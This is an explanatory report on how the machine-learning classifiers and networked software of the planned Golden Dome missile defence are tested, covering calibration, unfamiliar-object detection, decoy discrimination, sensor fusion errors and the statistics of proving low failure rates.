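Distribution shift can make even a familiar object look different, for example when it rains. Some radars record a range profile, which shows how strongly an object reflects at each distance along the line of sight. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) notes that profiles recorded in wet weather differ systematically from those recorded in calm weather. A classifier trained only on calm days may therefore fail on a type of aircraft it has seen thousands of times, though adding recordings made in rain to its training data would probably fix this.

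They would not help with a wholly new class, such as a drone that a manufacturer releases after the developers have finished collecting data.

Deception differs from accidental error because someone is trying to cause the mistake. The standard example is a decoy that travels beside a warhead. An error may rarely happen by accident, but an adversary who finds it can repeat it. Carchidi and Palmer warned in Forecast International that machine-learning models often share weaknesses, and that adversaries who understand these weaknesses may probe for them.

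Distribution shift, new classes of object and deception each need their own test. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) examines how well infrared detectors carry over between datasets with different cameras, recording methods and conditions. It measures the share of drones that a detector misses and the share of its detections that are false. This is a sensible way to measure distribution shift. Testing for new classes requires objects that developers have kept out of the training data, and testing for deception requires people who try to fool the system.

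### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. To check it, testers collect all the decisions with about 90% confidence and see whether about 90% of them are right. If the software is overconfident, engineers commonly divide all its scores by a constant, chosen using labelled data kept out of training. Dividing the research drone's scores by two lowers the software's confidence from 99.1% to 88%, but its top answer is still "cruise missile", which is wrong.

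A well-calibrated classifier can still be bad at telling objects apart. If 5% of tracks are hostile, software that reports a 5% chance of hostility for every track is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to fire at. Calibration also holds only for conditions and traffic like those in the tuning data, and no such data exist for a new object.

Some researchers therefore train models to produce a separate measure of uncertainty. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested a measure called vacuity, which should be high when the model has little evidence for any answer and could in principle help operators spot false alarms. Its average performance was misleading because it depended mostly on easy errors that already had low detection scores. Among confident detections, vacuity ranked errors no better than the detection score did.

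This is a serious weakness because software would fire on confident detections. Testers of the Defense Innovation Unit's planned threat tool would need to check its confidence scores separately for the most confident alerts, since scores that are good on average could still have the same problem there.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to measure how far a new input lies from the training data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on radar images of parked vehicles. The researchers, mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 versions of one classifier on simulated images of ten vehicles, adding heavy noise to help the classifiers cope with real images.

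Just before giving its answer, the classifier reduces each image to 256 numbers, which define a point in space. The detector measures the distance from a new image's point to the nearest point in a reference set of noisy simulated images, and flags the image as unfamiliar if that distance is greater than 99% of the corresponding distances within the reference set.

The detector flagged every photograph of an everyday object and every image of pure noise. Its results on other radar images were much less useful. The table gives these results for two of the 50 versions, A and D, which had the lowest and highest accuracy of the four that the team examined closely.

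| Test images | Version | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | A | 66.2% | 98.4% |
| Simulated, without the added noise | D | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Real, from similar angles | A | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| Real, from similar angles | D | 32.1% | 87.2% |
| Real, from a much higher angle | A | 87.7% | 26.3% |
| Real, from a much higher angle | D | 95.6% | 80.7% |

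Version D treated nine in ten clean simulated images as unfamiliar, yet classified almost all of them correctly. The detector flagged a similar share of the high-angle images for both versions, although one version was right three times as often as the other. Rainey and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar images cannot replace measuring accuracy.

The flags still had some value. On real images from similar angles, passing version D's 432 flagged images to a person would have raised its accuracy from 87.2% on the full set to 91.7% on the remaining 913. The flagged images included 96 of its 172 mistakes, leaving 76 unflagged. Version D had classified the other 336 flagged images correctly, so a person would have had to check three or four correct answers for every mistake caught. These figures may be slightly too favourable, because the team used some of the same real images to choose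 the noise level and to identify D as the best version.

Results for drones look better. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, identified drones and their controllers from radio signals. They trained a classifier on 20 known classes, one of them background noise, and held back five others for testing. They also trained a second model to generate artificial signals, and used the ones the classifier mistook for known classes as training examples of "unknown". The system correctly identified 95.1% of signals from the known classes and recognised 96.1% of signals from the five new classes as unknown. Receiving and processing a signal took less than a tenth of a second.

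Conditions were favourable, however, because the team used only signals recorded indoors or at short range. Many from farther away were too weak. Without a step that removed noise from the signals, the share of new types recognised as unknown fell to 65%. About one in six signals that the system called unknown came from a known class. A rival method caught nearly all the new types but identified only 91% of the known ones, with three types below 80%. If developers set software to flag more new objects as unknown, it will also reject more familiar ones.

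Liu and colleagues worked with real signals from 18 known and six unknown classes. Their system also sorts unknown signals into groups, which it can then learn as new types. This could shorten the time a new drone remains unfamiliar. Someone would still have to find out whether each group was hostile, because a radio signal may show the model of a drone but not who is flying it.

All these methods are less reliable when a new object closely resembles a known one. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes a method that makes small changes to a model's internal numbers and checks whether the answer changes. The method separates many known and unknown objects, but it can fail when the two overlap. The paper attributes this failure to the overlap itself, not to a flaw in the measure of uncertainty.

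### Passing doubtful cases to people

Abstention means the software leaves an input unclassified and passes the decision to a person or a default rule. The simplest version sets a minimum confidence for firing. Suppose that during a raid the software labels 1,000 tracks as hostile, of which 47 are harmless. Suppose also that its confidence scores are well calibrated and that most of the harmless tracks have low scores. The table shows the effect of different thresholds on these invented tracks.

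| Confidence needed to fire | Tracks fired at | Wrongful engagements | Tracks passed to people | Hostile tracks among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 900 | 17 | 100 | 70 |
| 95% | 800 | 9 | 200 | 162 |
| 99% | 600 | 3 | 400 | 356 |

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% cuts wrongful engagements from 17 to three, but it quadruples the number of tracks people must decide on. At ten seconds each, 400 tracks would occupy one officer for more than an hour, or ten officers for about seven minutes.

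If nobody decides in time, the default rule applies. Holding fire by default could let through as many as 356 hostile objects, while firing by default would hit the 44 harmless ones and bring wrongful engagements back to 47. The threshold therefore reduces harm only if enough people have enough time to decide on the remaining tracks, or if other weapons can deal with those tracks later.

It also does not prevent confident mistakes. Suppose 20 light aircraft of an unfamiliar type enter the area and the software labels each a cruise missile with 99.5% confidence. Even with the strictest threshold in the table, wrongful engagements rise from 3 to 23.

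Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, found that abstention can greatly help a classifier identify radars by their pulses when signals are weak. Their classifier rejects predictions it rates as unreliable. On artificial pulses, with noise 100 times as strong as the signal, this improved recall, the share of each type correctly identified, by up to 46%. That figure is a best case, and how useful the improvement is depends on how many pulses the classifier rejects.

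Vacuity did poorly on confident drone detections, and Rabie and colleagues used an uncertainty measure from the same family. The two results are probably compatible, because heavy noise makes a signal look doubtful, whereas an unfamiliar object may give a clear signal that resembles the wrong class.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can be added to any trained classifier. It produces a list of possible labels for each object, with a mathematical guarantee of how often the list contains the correct one. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

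In a common version, engineers take n labelled tracks that they did not use for training. For each one they calculate a score, s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly. The engineers then choose an acceptable error rate, α, and find the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call that score q. For a new track, the list contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. The guarantee is

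P(the list contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new track's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls among the k lowest is at least k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) states that exchangeability is the only assumption. The classifier can be poor, but the lists will then be long.

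Suppose there are 999 such tracks, α is 1% and the 990th smallest score is 0.93. Each list then includes every label with a probability of at least 7%. If a new track has probabilities of 80% for cruise missile, 15% for business jet and 5% for bird, the list contains "cruise missile" and "business jet". A sensible rule would let the software fire only if every label on the list was hostile, so it would refer this track to a person.

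*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that the guarantee holds on average over all inputs, but not necessarily at the same rate for each one. Among 990 airliners and ten cruise missiles, the lists could omit the true label for all ten missiles and still include it for 99% of the objects. Engineers can calibrate each class separately, but for an error rate of one in a million they would need at least 999,999 examples per class, because with fewer the method has to put every label on the list. The guarantee does not cover a new class, because its label is not among the options.

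An adversary who adapts breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose that 1% of past tracks followed a flight pattern for which the list contains the true label only 10% of the time, compared with 99.9% for all other tracks. Overall, the lists are then right 99% of the time. If the enemy notices and half the tracks in the next raid follow that pattern, the lists will be right only about 55% of the time. Recalibrating after the raid would help with later raids if analysts could establish what the objects were.

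*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), which applies conformal prediction to aircraft cameras, describes variants meant to keep the guarantee valid under distribution shift or deliberate interference. Such guarantees generally require engineers to assume in advance a limit on how much the inputs will change. That may be reasonable for a camera approaching a runway, but an enemy has no reason to stay within the limit.

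### Warheads and decoys

Telling warheads from decoys in space, which missile engineers call discrimination, combines most of these difficulties. It also includes ruling out the used rocket stages and fuel tanks that normally accompany a warhead, according to the Federation of American Scientists' account of a study by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a revision of a 2022 study, explains why it is hard to tell warheads from decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a light decoy follows the same path as a warhead for 20 to 30 minutes. An attacker can make decoys resemble the warhead or change how the warhead appears, and the defence is unlikely to have detailed information about either beforehand. The atmosphere strips light decoys away only in about the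 last ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

Suppose one warhead travels with 20 decoys that the sensors cannot tell from it. A perfectly calibrated classifier would give each object about a 5% chance of being the warhead. Those figures would be correct but would not help anyone choose a target. Griffin's advice to go after anything in the cloud would mean shooting at all 21 objects. The American Physical Society writes that the US system would fire four or five interceptors at each object it could not rule out. At that rate, the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California would cover eight to 11 objects.

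Flight tests have not shown whether the system can do better. It hit its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests between 1999 and the study's revision. According to the study, the decoys in these tests were deliberately made much brighter or dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. The tests therefore showed that the interceptor could recognise a difference its makers knew about, which is much easier than dealing with an unfamiliar decoy.

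Iron Dome and Patriot provide little evidence about whether a defence system can handle decoys, because both intercept inside the atmosphere, where light decoys do not work. Scientific American reported that the missiles Israel faced in June 2025 also carried few, if any, meaningful countermeasures.

The study concludes that, over the 15 years it covers, the current system cannot be expected to be reliable against anything beyond the simplest attacks. It considered only attacks by one or ten North Korean missiles. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) argue that Russia and China could easily obtain highly effective countermeasures.

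The Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 edition. The agency's spokesman said that since 2017 the system had undergone two realistic tests against intercontinental-range targets with countermeasures, and had identified and destroyed both warheads, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against 'realistic' ICBM threats* (2022). Officials and other supporters have long argued that outside studies rely on old data because the current data are classified. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, replied that his group had all the information it needed to judge such general questions.

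The agency's objection has some merit, since outsiders cannot know everything its sensors measure. But two successes are a small sample, and the Pentagon's own test office credits the system only with stopping a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures". The American Physical Society reached a similar conclusion.

Peter Huessy, a supporter of Golden Dome, writes in RealClearWire's *Defending America or Inviting an Attack?* (2025) that defences against long-range missiles have succeeded in up to 70% of tests, but the 11 hits in 20 tests amount to 55%. He also argues that a limited attack is more likely than a massive one, and that even an imperfect defence makes an attacker less sure of success. These may be good reasons to build a defence, but they do not show whether its software could find a warhead among good decoys.

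Henry Obering, who directed the Missile Defense Agency from 2004 to 2009, accepts more of the critics' case. In *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* (2026), he writes that the current system can recognise simple decoys but would struggle with advanced ones from Russia or China. He proposes tracking missiles continuously from launch, putting several kill vehicles (the parts that hit the target) on each interceptor, and destroying missiles before they release their decoys.

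Continuous tracking could provide new information, such as a view of the missile releasing its load. Extra kill vehicles would allow more shots, but the American Physical Society points out that they would not help identify the warhead. Destroying the missile during its boost phase would avoid the decoys, if the interceptors could reach it in time. The society estimates that this would take at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors for a single solid-fuelled North Korean missile, and about 16,000 for ten launched together.

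Those estimates assume that the network fires almost automatically, less than a minute after detecting the launch. Interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile might also have to fly over China, and any that missed could come down in China or Russia. According to the study, such a network would therefore have to distinguish a threatening launch from other events with "very high confidence".

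## Why tested parts do not make a tested network

Golden Dome would join sensors, computers and weapons that different companies built for different armed services. Even if each part passed its own tests, the network could still fire at the wrong object, because every part acts on information from the others. If a shot requires all ten parts in a chain to work, and each works 99% of the time, the chain works about 90% of the time. That figure assumes that the parts fail independently and that nothing goes wrong in the connections between them.

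### Merging reports into one picture

The software draws a region around each existing track's predicted position to decide whether a new radar report belongs to that track. A report inside the region updates the track, and a report outside every region starts a new track.

Small errors can disrupt this process. A radar that points 0.2 degrees off misplaces an object 200 kilometres away by about 700 metres. If a second radar points correctly and the region extends only 500 metres, the network will show two tracks for one aircraft. Engineers can widen the region, but the software may then merge the tracks of two aircraft flying close together.

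Late data can cause a similar problem to mismatched radar clocks. If a late report has no accurate timestamp, the software cannot correct for the delay and may start a second track behind the first.

Two tracks can also swap identities. Suppose a cruise missile passes close to an airliner that the network has identified from its transponder. After the next radar sweep, the software has to work out which echo is which. If it chooses wrongly, it labels the missile an airliner and the airliner a missile. The numbers of tracks and threats are still right, so an operator may not notice. The airliner's next transponder reply should expose the mistake, but it may come too late. A wrong identity, whatever its cause, can lead a crew to fire at its own side, as the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg did in December 2024.

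The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which links different radars and launchers so that soldiers can use them together, showed false and duplicate tracks in a 2016 trial. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, workstations showed multiple false tracks during most of one long phase, when only one test aircraft was flying. IBCS also had "significant problems with dual tracks" on Link 16, a radio network that US and allied forces use to share tracks. The software tested was immature and is now ten years old. But the trial was also the Army's first attempt to connect IBCS to the Marine Corps' air-operations centre, and Golden Dome would have to connect about a dozen command systems.

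### One report counted twice

Combining sensors should make the network more certain. Suppose a track is equally likely to be hostile or harmless, and two independent sensors each favour "hostile" nine to one. That means a hostile object is nine times as likely as a harmless one to produce each reading. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios, L₁ and L₂:

new odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ = 1 × 9 × 9 = 81.

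Odds of 81 to 1 equal a probability of 98.8%. But if both sensors rely on the same report, the second adds no information and the correct probability stays at 90%. With a firing threshold of 95%, the network should fire only if the sensors are independent, but software that always assumes independence will fire in both cases.

A network can overestimate the odds that a track is hostile even when every sensor works correctly. A satellite might warn a ship of a probable missile, and the ship's software might label its own track hostile partly because of that warning. The ship then sends its label to the network, which already has the satellite's report and counts the two as separate evidence. If the network receives the same report of nine-to-one odds through five systems and counts each copy as separate evidence, it will calculate odds of 59,049 to 1 without any new observation.

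Designers can prevent this by attaching a record of origin to every report, or by sharing the original measurements instead of each system's conclusions. Every connected system has to preserve those records, including systems that engineers designed decades ago, and raw measurements take up more radio capacity. If the origin is unknown, the software can use a more cautious rule:

new odds = starting odds × L₁ʷ × L₂¹⁻ʷ,

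where w is a weight between 0 and 1. With two ratios of nine, the result is nine whatever the weight, so a repeated report does no harm. But the rule also gives 90% when the sensors really are independent, and the network may then hold fire on a real missile.

Sensors can make the same error even when their reports have separate origins. Two infrared satellites might both register sunlight on clouds as missile exhaust, as the Soviet system did in 1983. A record of where each report came from would correctly show two sources, but the network would still overestimate the probability of a launch.

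### Which interceptor takes which missile

Once the network has its tracks, it must assign interceptors to them. In the invented case below, two batteries have one interceptor each, and the table gives each battery's chance of destroying each missile.

| Battery | Missile 1 | Missile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% |
| B | 85% | Out of range |

In an example with two batteries and two missiles, battery A has a 90% chance of hitting missile 1 and an 80% chance of hitting missile 2. Battery B can reach only missile 1, which it has an 85% chance of hitting. If both fire at missile 1, they would destroy 0.985 missiles on average. If A fires at missile 2 instead, the average rises to 1.65. But A's own hit rate would fall from 90% to 80%, so a test that scored each battery separately would rate the worse plan higher.

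In general, the software tries to minimise the expected harm from all the missiles:

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ.

Here Vⱼ is the harm missile j would do, pᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if that interceptor fires at it and 0 if not. Each interceptor can be fired at one missile or held back, so 20 interceptors and ten missiles allow 11²⁰ possible plans, or about 700 billion billion. Software can often find a good plan quickly without examining them all, but no known method quickly finds the best plan in every large case.

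A good plan also depends on correct tracks. If one missile appears as two, the software may send a second interceptor after an object that does not exist.

Gopalaswamy and Dant expect assigning weapons to targets to be much harder for Golden Dome than for existing defences. An orbital interceptor can hit a missile during its boost phase only if its orbit brings it close enough before the missile's engines stop. The software would have to match interceptors to perhaps hundreds of launches in seconds and decide which missiles to leave for later layers. It would also have to account for the several seconds each laser must stay on one target before turning to the next.

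They also cite the Red Sea, where US warships destroyed hundreds of drones with interceptors that cost about a hundred times as much. Each crew had a good reason to protect its ship, but the fleet was using up expensive missiles on cheap targets.

### More combinations than anyone can test

A network of 12 command systems, each running one of three software versions, would have 3¹², or 531,441, possible combinations of versions. If the network also had 20 communication links, each either working or broken, the total would be about 557 billion. Testing them all at one per second would take more than 17,000 years, even without varying the sensors, the weapons or the enemy's attack.

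Many faults appear when just two conditions meet, so testers do not need to try every combination of conditions. Eight well-chosen tests can put any two of the 20 links through all four of their joint states: both working, both broken, or either one broken alone. DOT&E supports this kind of statistical planning, known as design of experiments, as a way to get the most from scarce tests. But eight tests cannot cover every combination of working and broken states for every three links, and a single success does not show that the network would succeed repeatedly under the same conditions.

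The software also changes between tests. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, who heads the Missile Defense Agency, said the agency used to be far too slow to send updates to crews. During a crisis, with sailors under attack, it cut the whole process to less than a week, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy*. Fast updates can save lives, but a week is too short to repeat a series of live flight tests. Automated tests can check each new version for many known faults, but they are much less likely to reveal a new problem between two systems if nobody has accurately simulated their connection.

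### Faults that several parts share

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Suppose a network has two computers for the same job, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both computers fail together once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that 10% of each computer's failures come from a shared cause. With q for the failure rate and β for the shared portion, the chance that both fail is

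βq + ((1 − β)q)² = 0.1% + 0.0081%,

or about 11 times as high as before. A third computer would lower it only from 0.108% to 0.100%, and no number of further computers could bring it below that.

Parts may fail together because they share software. Identical programs given the same input will usually make the same mistake, so running a copy on a second computer protects against broken hardware but not against a bad rule. Shared training data can have the same effect and is harder to notice. Two companies might write separate classifiers but train both on Ukrainian recordings that contain no airliners. If both classifiers then mistook a business jet for a cruise missile, their agreement would seem to confirm the identification.

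Golden Dome may have a shared component of this sort. General Guetlein said in August that his office had set up a "digital ecosystem" called ApexR to combine sensor data, interpret them with AI and use them in operations, according to Aerospace America (2026). ApexR could solve much of the problem Dan Knight described, that data sit in the wrong places, but it could also pass one wrong label to every weapon that relies on it. The Pentagon has not published enough of the design to show whether those weapons would have another source to check the label against.

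### How networks can contain errors

Supporters of networked defence can fairly reply that a network also corrects mistakes. If one radar fails, others may still see the target, and a radar and an infrared camera are less likely to make the same mistake than two radars. A decentralised network lets a battery keep fighting after it loses contact with headquarters. Standard interfaces reduce the number of connections that engineers have to build and test. Linking each of 12 systems directly to every other takes 66 connections, but with a common standard each system needs only one.

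Flight tests provide some evidence for these benefits. In one, IBCS combined data from several sensors under electronic attack, tracked two cruise-missile targets continuously and defeated both, according to 256 Today's *Northrop Grumman’s IBCS developed at Redstone Arsenal*. In another, it started a track from missile-warning data before any ground-based sensor could detect the target.

Combat provides stronger evidence. Collins told the House in written testimony that MDA's command software linked Aegis, Patriot and THAAD, an Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles, during Iran's missile attacks on Israel and its neighbours. He had earlier told the Senate that widely spaced sensors and different kinds of weapon raise the chance of a successful interception. Collins runs the agency responsible for the network, but these were large attacks with real missiles, so his account is good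 evidence that separately built systems can work together under pressure.

It is weaker evidence for a new network. Collins credited years of training, during which Americans and Israelis planned and rehearsed the defence on a shared test bed. Israel also closed its airspace during the main attacks, so the fighting did little to test whether the network would avoid firing on airliners.

Each safeguard also has a weakness. Batteries that lose contact with one another are more likely to fire at the same missile. A standard message format lets two systems exchange the word "hostile", but their designers may have set different conditions for using it. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to require open interfaces and appoint a neutral integrator, because a decision layer from one provider could become a single point of failure. Open interfaces would make a faulty component easier to replace,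 but a fault in a shared interface could still affect every system that uses it.

### The Golden Dome tests of 2026

The nine companies building Golden Dome's command layer held a live demonstration early in the year. Guetlein said in March that the demonstration showed the layer was "comparable" to older MDA and Army systems, but gave no details, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Two larger tests followed, both using live fire, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. In January, Guetlein had asked MDA for a summer test, and several agencies organised it from scratch in less than six months. According to DefenseScoop, the programme's vice director, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the programme wanted to strain the test ranges more than ever before, as well as validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. Gibson explained in SIGNAL Media's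 *Golden Dome for America Invites Industry Partnerships* (2026) that the programme deliberately waited until after the tests to discuss them.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave a more dramatic account of a June test, probably the one at White Sands, since the month matches. He said a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" drones and cruise missiles with directed energy, defeating every threat. The Debrief's *Golden Dome Advances with Deployment of New Counter-Missile Capability* (2026) quotes his statement and notes that the Pentagon supplied no technical details.

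Guetlein did not identify the equipment. He said both tests showed that the sensors, command system and weapons would be effective against threats "as they are currently designed". He added that White Sands was only "a fraction" of what the programme had to do for 2028.

None of these officials said how many targets there were, how many arrived at once or whether the testers cut any links. Nor did they say whether the software had to recognise friendly or civilian aircraft and hold fire. "Autonomously" might mean that nobody approved the shots, or that a person approved them and the machine did the rest. The tests are reasonable evidence that newly connected equipment can find and destroy staged targets, but they provide almost no public evidence about wrongful engagements.

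The competition to build orbital interceptors tests the whole network last. The first of its four stages, which Guetlein calls gates, covers the design and component tests. In the next three, the companies have to build something that can go into space, prove that it works there, and prove that it works as part of Golden Dome. According to the Arms Control Association, the contractors did not have to demonstrate the same capabilities at the first gate. Engineers often have good reasons to work in this order, but faults that appear only in the full network will emerge late, when they are expensive to fix.

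Gibson said larger and more complex tests would follow over the next year if Congress funded them. He also said the programme's goal is "to learn where failure is", which is a better aim for a test than a flawless result.

### What the Army's command system has shown

IBCS has a longer public record. Its manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, counts 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015, according to ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025). But that period includes the troubled 2016 trial.

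In that trial, DOT&E found a 6% chance that the system would run for 72 hours without a failure serious enough to stop it. The requirement was 90%. If failures occur at a constant rate, a 6% chance means one about every 26 hours, and the required 90% means one about every 680. Operators' workstations froze, and half the repairs took longer than about 13 minutes. Communications relays also failed, cutting off radars and launchers from the network. An interception takes only minutes, so a system can succeed in every flight test and still break down about once a day.

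Calling a test "successful" can also obscure problems. Janes' *US Army wrapping up ‘successful’ IBCS limited user test* reported that the Army called an August 2020 live-fire test successful while still investigating why one Patriot interceptor had not launched as planned.

The Army later tested IBCS much more thoroughly, from August 2021 to October 2022, using three missile flights, long periods of tracking live aircraft, and simulations it had accredited. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, and IBCS received approval for full production in April 2023. This suggests that the system had improved a great deal, but the results are classified. A year later, DOT&E was still asking the Army to complete the corrections DOT&E had recommended in its classified report.

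IBCS took seven years to get from the failed trial to that approval, and it connected only a few types of radar and launcher. Golden Dome can reuse mature equipment, but it has to connect far more of it by 2028.

Adding new parts to IBCS has also proved slow. DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)* describes a yearly campaign that the Army began in 2023 to test its air defences as a single system. The first round connected one new radar to one command centre and four simulated launchers. DOT&E found it inadequate for judging the radar's effectiveness because the simulations were immature and unaccredited. The second round added a new launcher, but the plan kept it and the radar on separate networks, so the tests could not reveal faults that arise only when the two interact.

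The 2025 round tested IBCS itself. Problems with the simulated threats delayed its start and pushed DOT&E's assessment into 2026. Flight tests that year went better. In August, IBCS and the new radar tracked a target that imitated a cruise missile or aircraft, and a Patriot interceptor destroyed it. *Army successfully demonstrates LTAMDS 360-degree capability* (Ames, 2025) described the test as proof that the radar could support an engagement in any direction. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) reported another success in October, under what the Army called contested conditions.

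The Army planned to put several new radars and launchers on one network for the first time in 2026, partly to prepare for the defence of Guam. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* had already found the new radar "not currently suitable" because it was unreliable and took too long to set up and move. The radar's 2026 test plan also left out cyberattacks. After the test, the Army intends to send two specially configured radars to Guam. These differ from the version it plans to produce, so even a good result would not establish how that version will perform in the network.

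## How much testing a claim of reliability requires

One successful test shows that a system can work, but testers need many trials to show that it will rarely fail, and the number rises quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. A network that watches ordinary air traffic may need a false-alarm rate of one in a million tracks or lower. Testers can use simple statistics to calculate how many trials would support such a claim.

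### The number of failure-free trials

Suppose software fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of 299 successes in a row is just under 5%. A tester who sees 299 successes can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

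n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, this is very close to 3/p. The 95% confidence level means that software with a failure rate of p or worse would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that software that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below p.

Testers can allow a few failures if they decide on the number beforehand, but they then need more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
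|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

Software that only just meets the requirement will probably fail the test. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need to fail at most about once in 2,800 trials, a rate 28 times lower than the test can demonstrate.

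A system can have a perfect record over a small number of tests and still have a substantial failure rate. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 16 interceptions in 16 attempts for the Army's THAAD system. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above about 17%.

### What counts as a trial

Testers measure wrongful engagements with harmless tracks, and each track that the software assesses and could decide to fire at is one trial. Measuring missed threats requires hostile objects. A radar that updates an airliner's position every ten seconds produces 360 readings in an hour, but these amount to roughly one trial, because software that judges the first reading correctly will probably judge the rest correctly too.

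Testers also have to define success in advance. In a 2006 test, a US interceptor struck its target with a glancing blow but did not destroy it. The Pentagon counts the test as a success. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* counts it as a failure and quotes Michael Gilmore, then head of the Pentagon's test office, as calling it "a hit, but not a kill". Similarly, if a classifier refers an airliner to an operator who is too busy to look at it, testers could score that as a success, a failure or neither.

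The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose software mistakes one airliner in 1,000 for a missile during severe storms, and 1% of flights take place in such storms. The storms alone would produce one false alarm per 100,000 flights, ten times the limit of one in a million. Three million trials in good weather would not reveal this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from measurements in another.

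Developers could probably collect enough evidence to test claims about ordinary airliners. At 45,000 flights a day, US air traffic reaches three million flights in about 67 days. If military radars recorded those flights, a computer replaying ten tracks a second could run them all in less than four days. Many flights repeat the same routes, though, so they are not fully independent trials. Unusual cases, such as an airliner with a broken transponder, would still be too rare to provide enough evidence.

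Flight tests against missiles are much slower. The Missile Defense Agency plans at least one test opportunity every three months, according to Collins. At four tests a year, 299 tests would take 75 years.

Simulation can supply the missing trials, but the result depends on how well the simulation matches reality. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were no longer about the number of trials but about the equipment that runs them and the program that decides whether each answer is right.

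### What happens when the software changes

If engineers correct a fault in a classifier after it has passed three million trials, the corrected version is, strictly speaking, a different and untested program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a correction can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and that testers need to run the corrected program for a long time before they can be confident this has not happened.

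When engineers change a system, how much of the earlier test evidence still applies depends on what they changed. A new colour on the operator's display should not affect classification, but retraining a machine-learning model can change all its internal numbers, so it might classify any track differently. Engineers can replay old recordings to look for new mistakes, but if they keep adjusting the model until it handles them correctly, the recordings become training data and are no longer an independent test.

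Repeated attempts also weaken a test. A program with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 299 trials by luck. If developers submit 20 such programs, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The tester therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

Fixing faults improves software, but with diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command-and-control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing reveals the most frequent faults first. The remaining ones take longer to appear, and removing them improves reliability less.

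Frequent updates leave little time to gather evidence about any one version. According to Collins, the agency's THAAD office sent crews a series of new software versions during the fighting in the Middle East. Each one made the record of earlier versions less informative.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Aviation engineers encountered this problem decades ago. An airliner's most critical systems must usually have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software allowed an average of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, or ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

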